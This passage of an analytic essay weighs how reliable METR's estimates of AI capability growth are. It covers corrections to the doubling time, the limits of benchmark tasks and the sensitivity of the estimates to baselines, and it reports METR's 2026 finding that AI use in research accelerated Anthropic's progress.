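Corrections have changed the doubling time less than the choice of starting date has. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modeling mistake had lowered the estimates for recent systems by up to 20 percent. Lowering only the end of a two-year trend by 20 percent would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 93. METR also warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to how researchers analyze them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

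The tasks may be a bigger problem than the statistics. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. That length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is a good reason to doubt the extrapolations, though four months is an even shorter period than the ones he criticizes.

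METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data, trying to measure the feedback. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty. This evidence is newer and more direct than the engineers' survey behind the estimate of 9 percent per point, and it makes the feedback look more important than it did in September.

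The estimated acceleration still depends on the baseline, and METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25 percent faster than METR's baseline, the acceleration shrinks from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5. Most of the baseline period also falls in the stretch since 2024 that looks unusually fast on METR's time-horizon chart. The two measures cover different systems and abilities, so they don't contradict each other, but a forecaster could treat the same months as evidence of acceleration or as the normal pace before it.

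The apparent trend also depends on which models are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump, but he argues that this reading no longer worked once METR added unreleased models. Outsiders can't fully check this because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.
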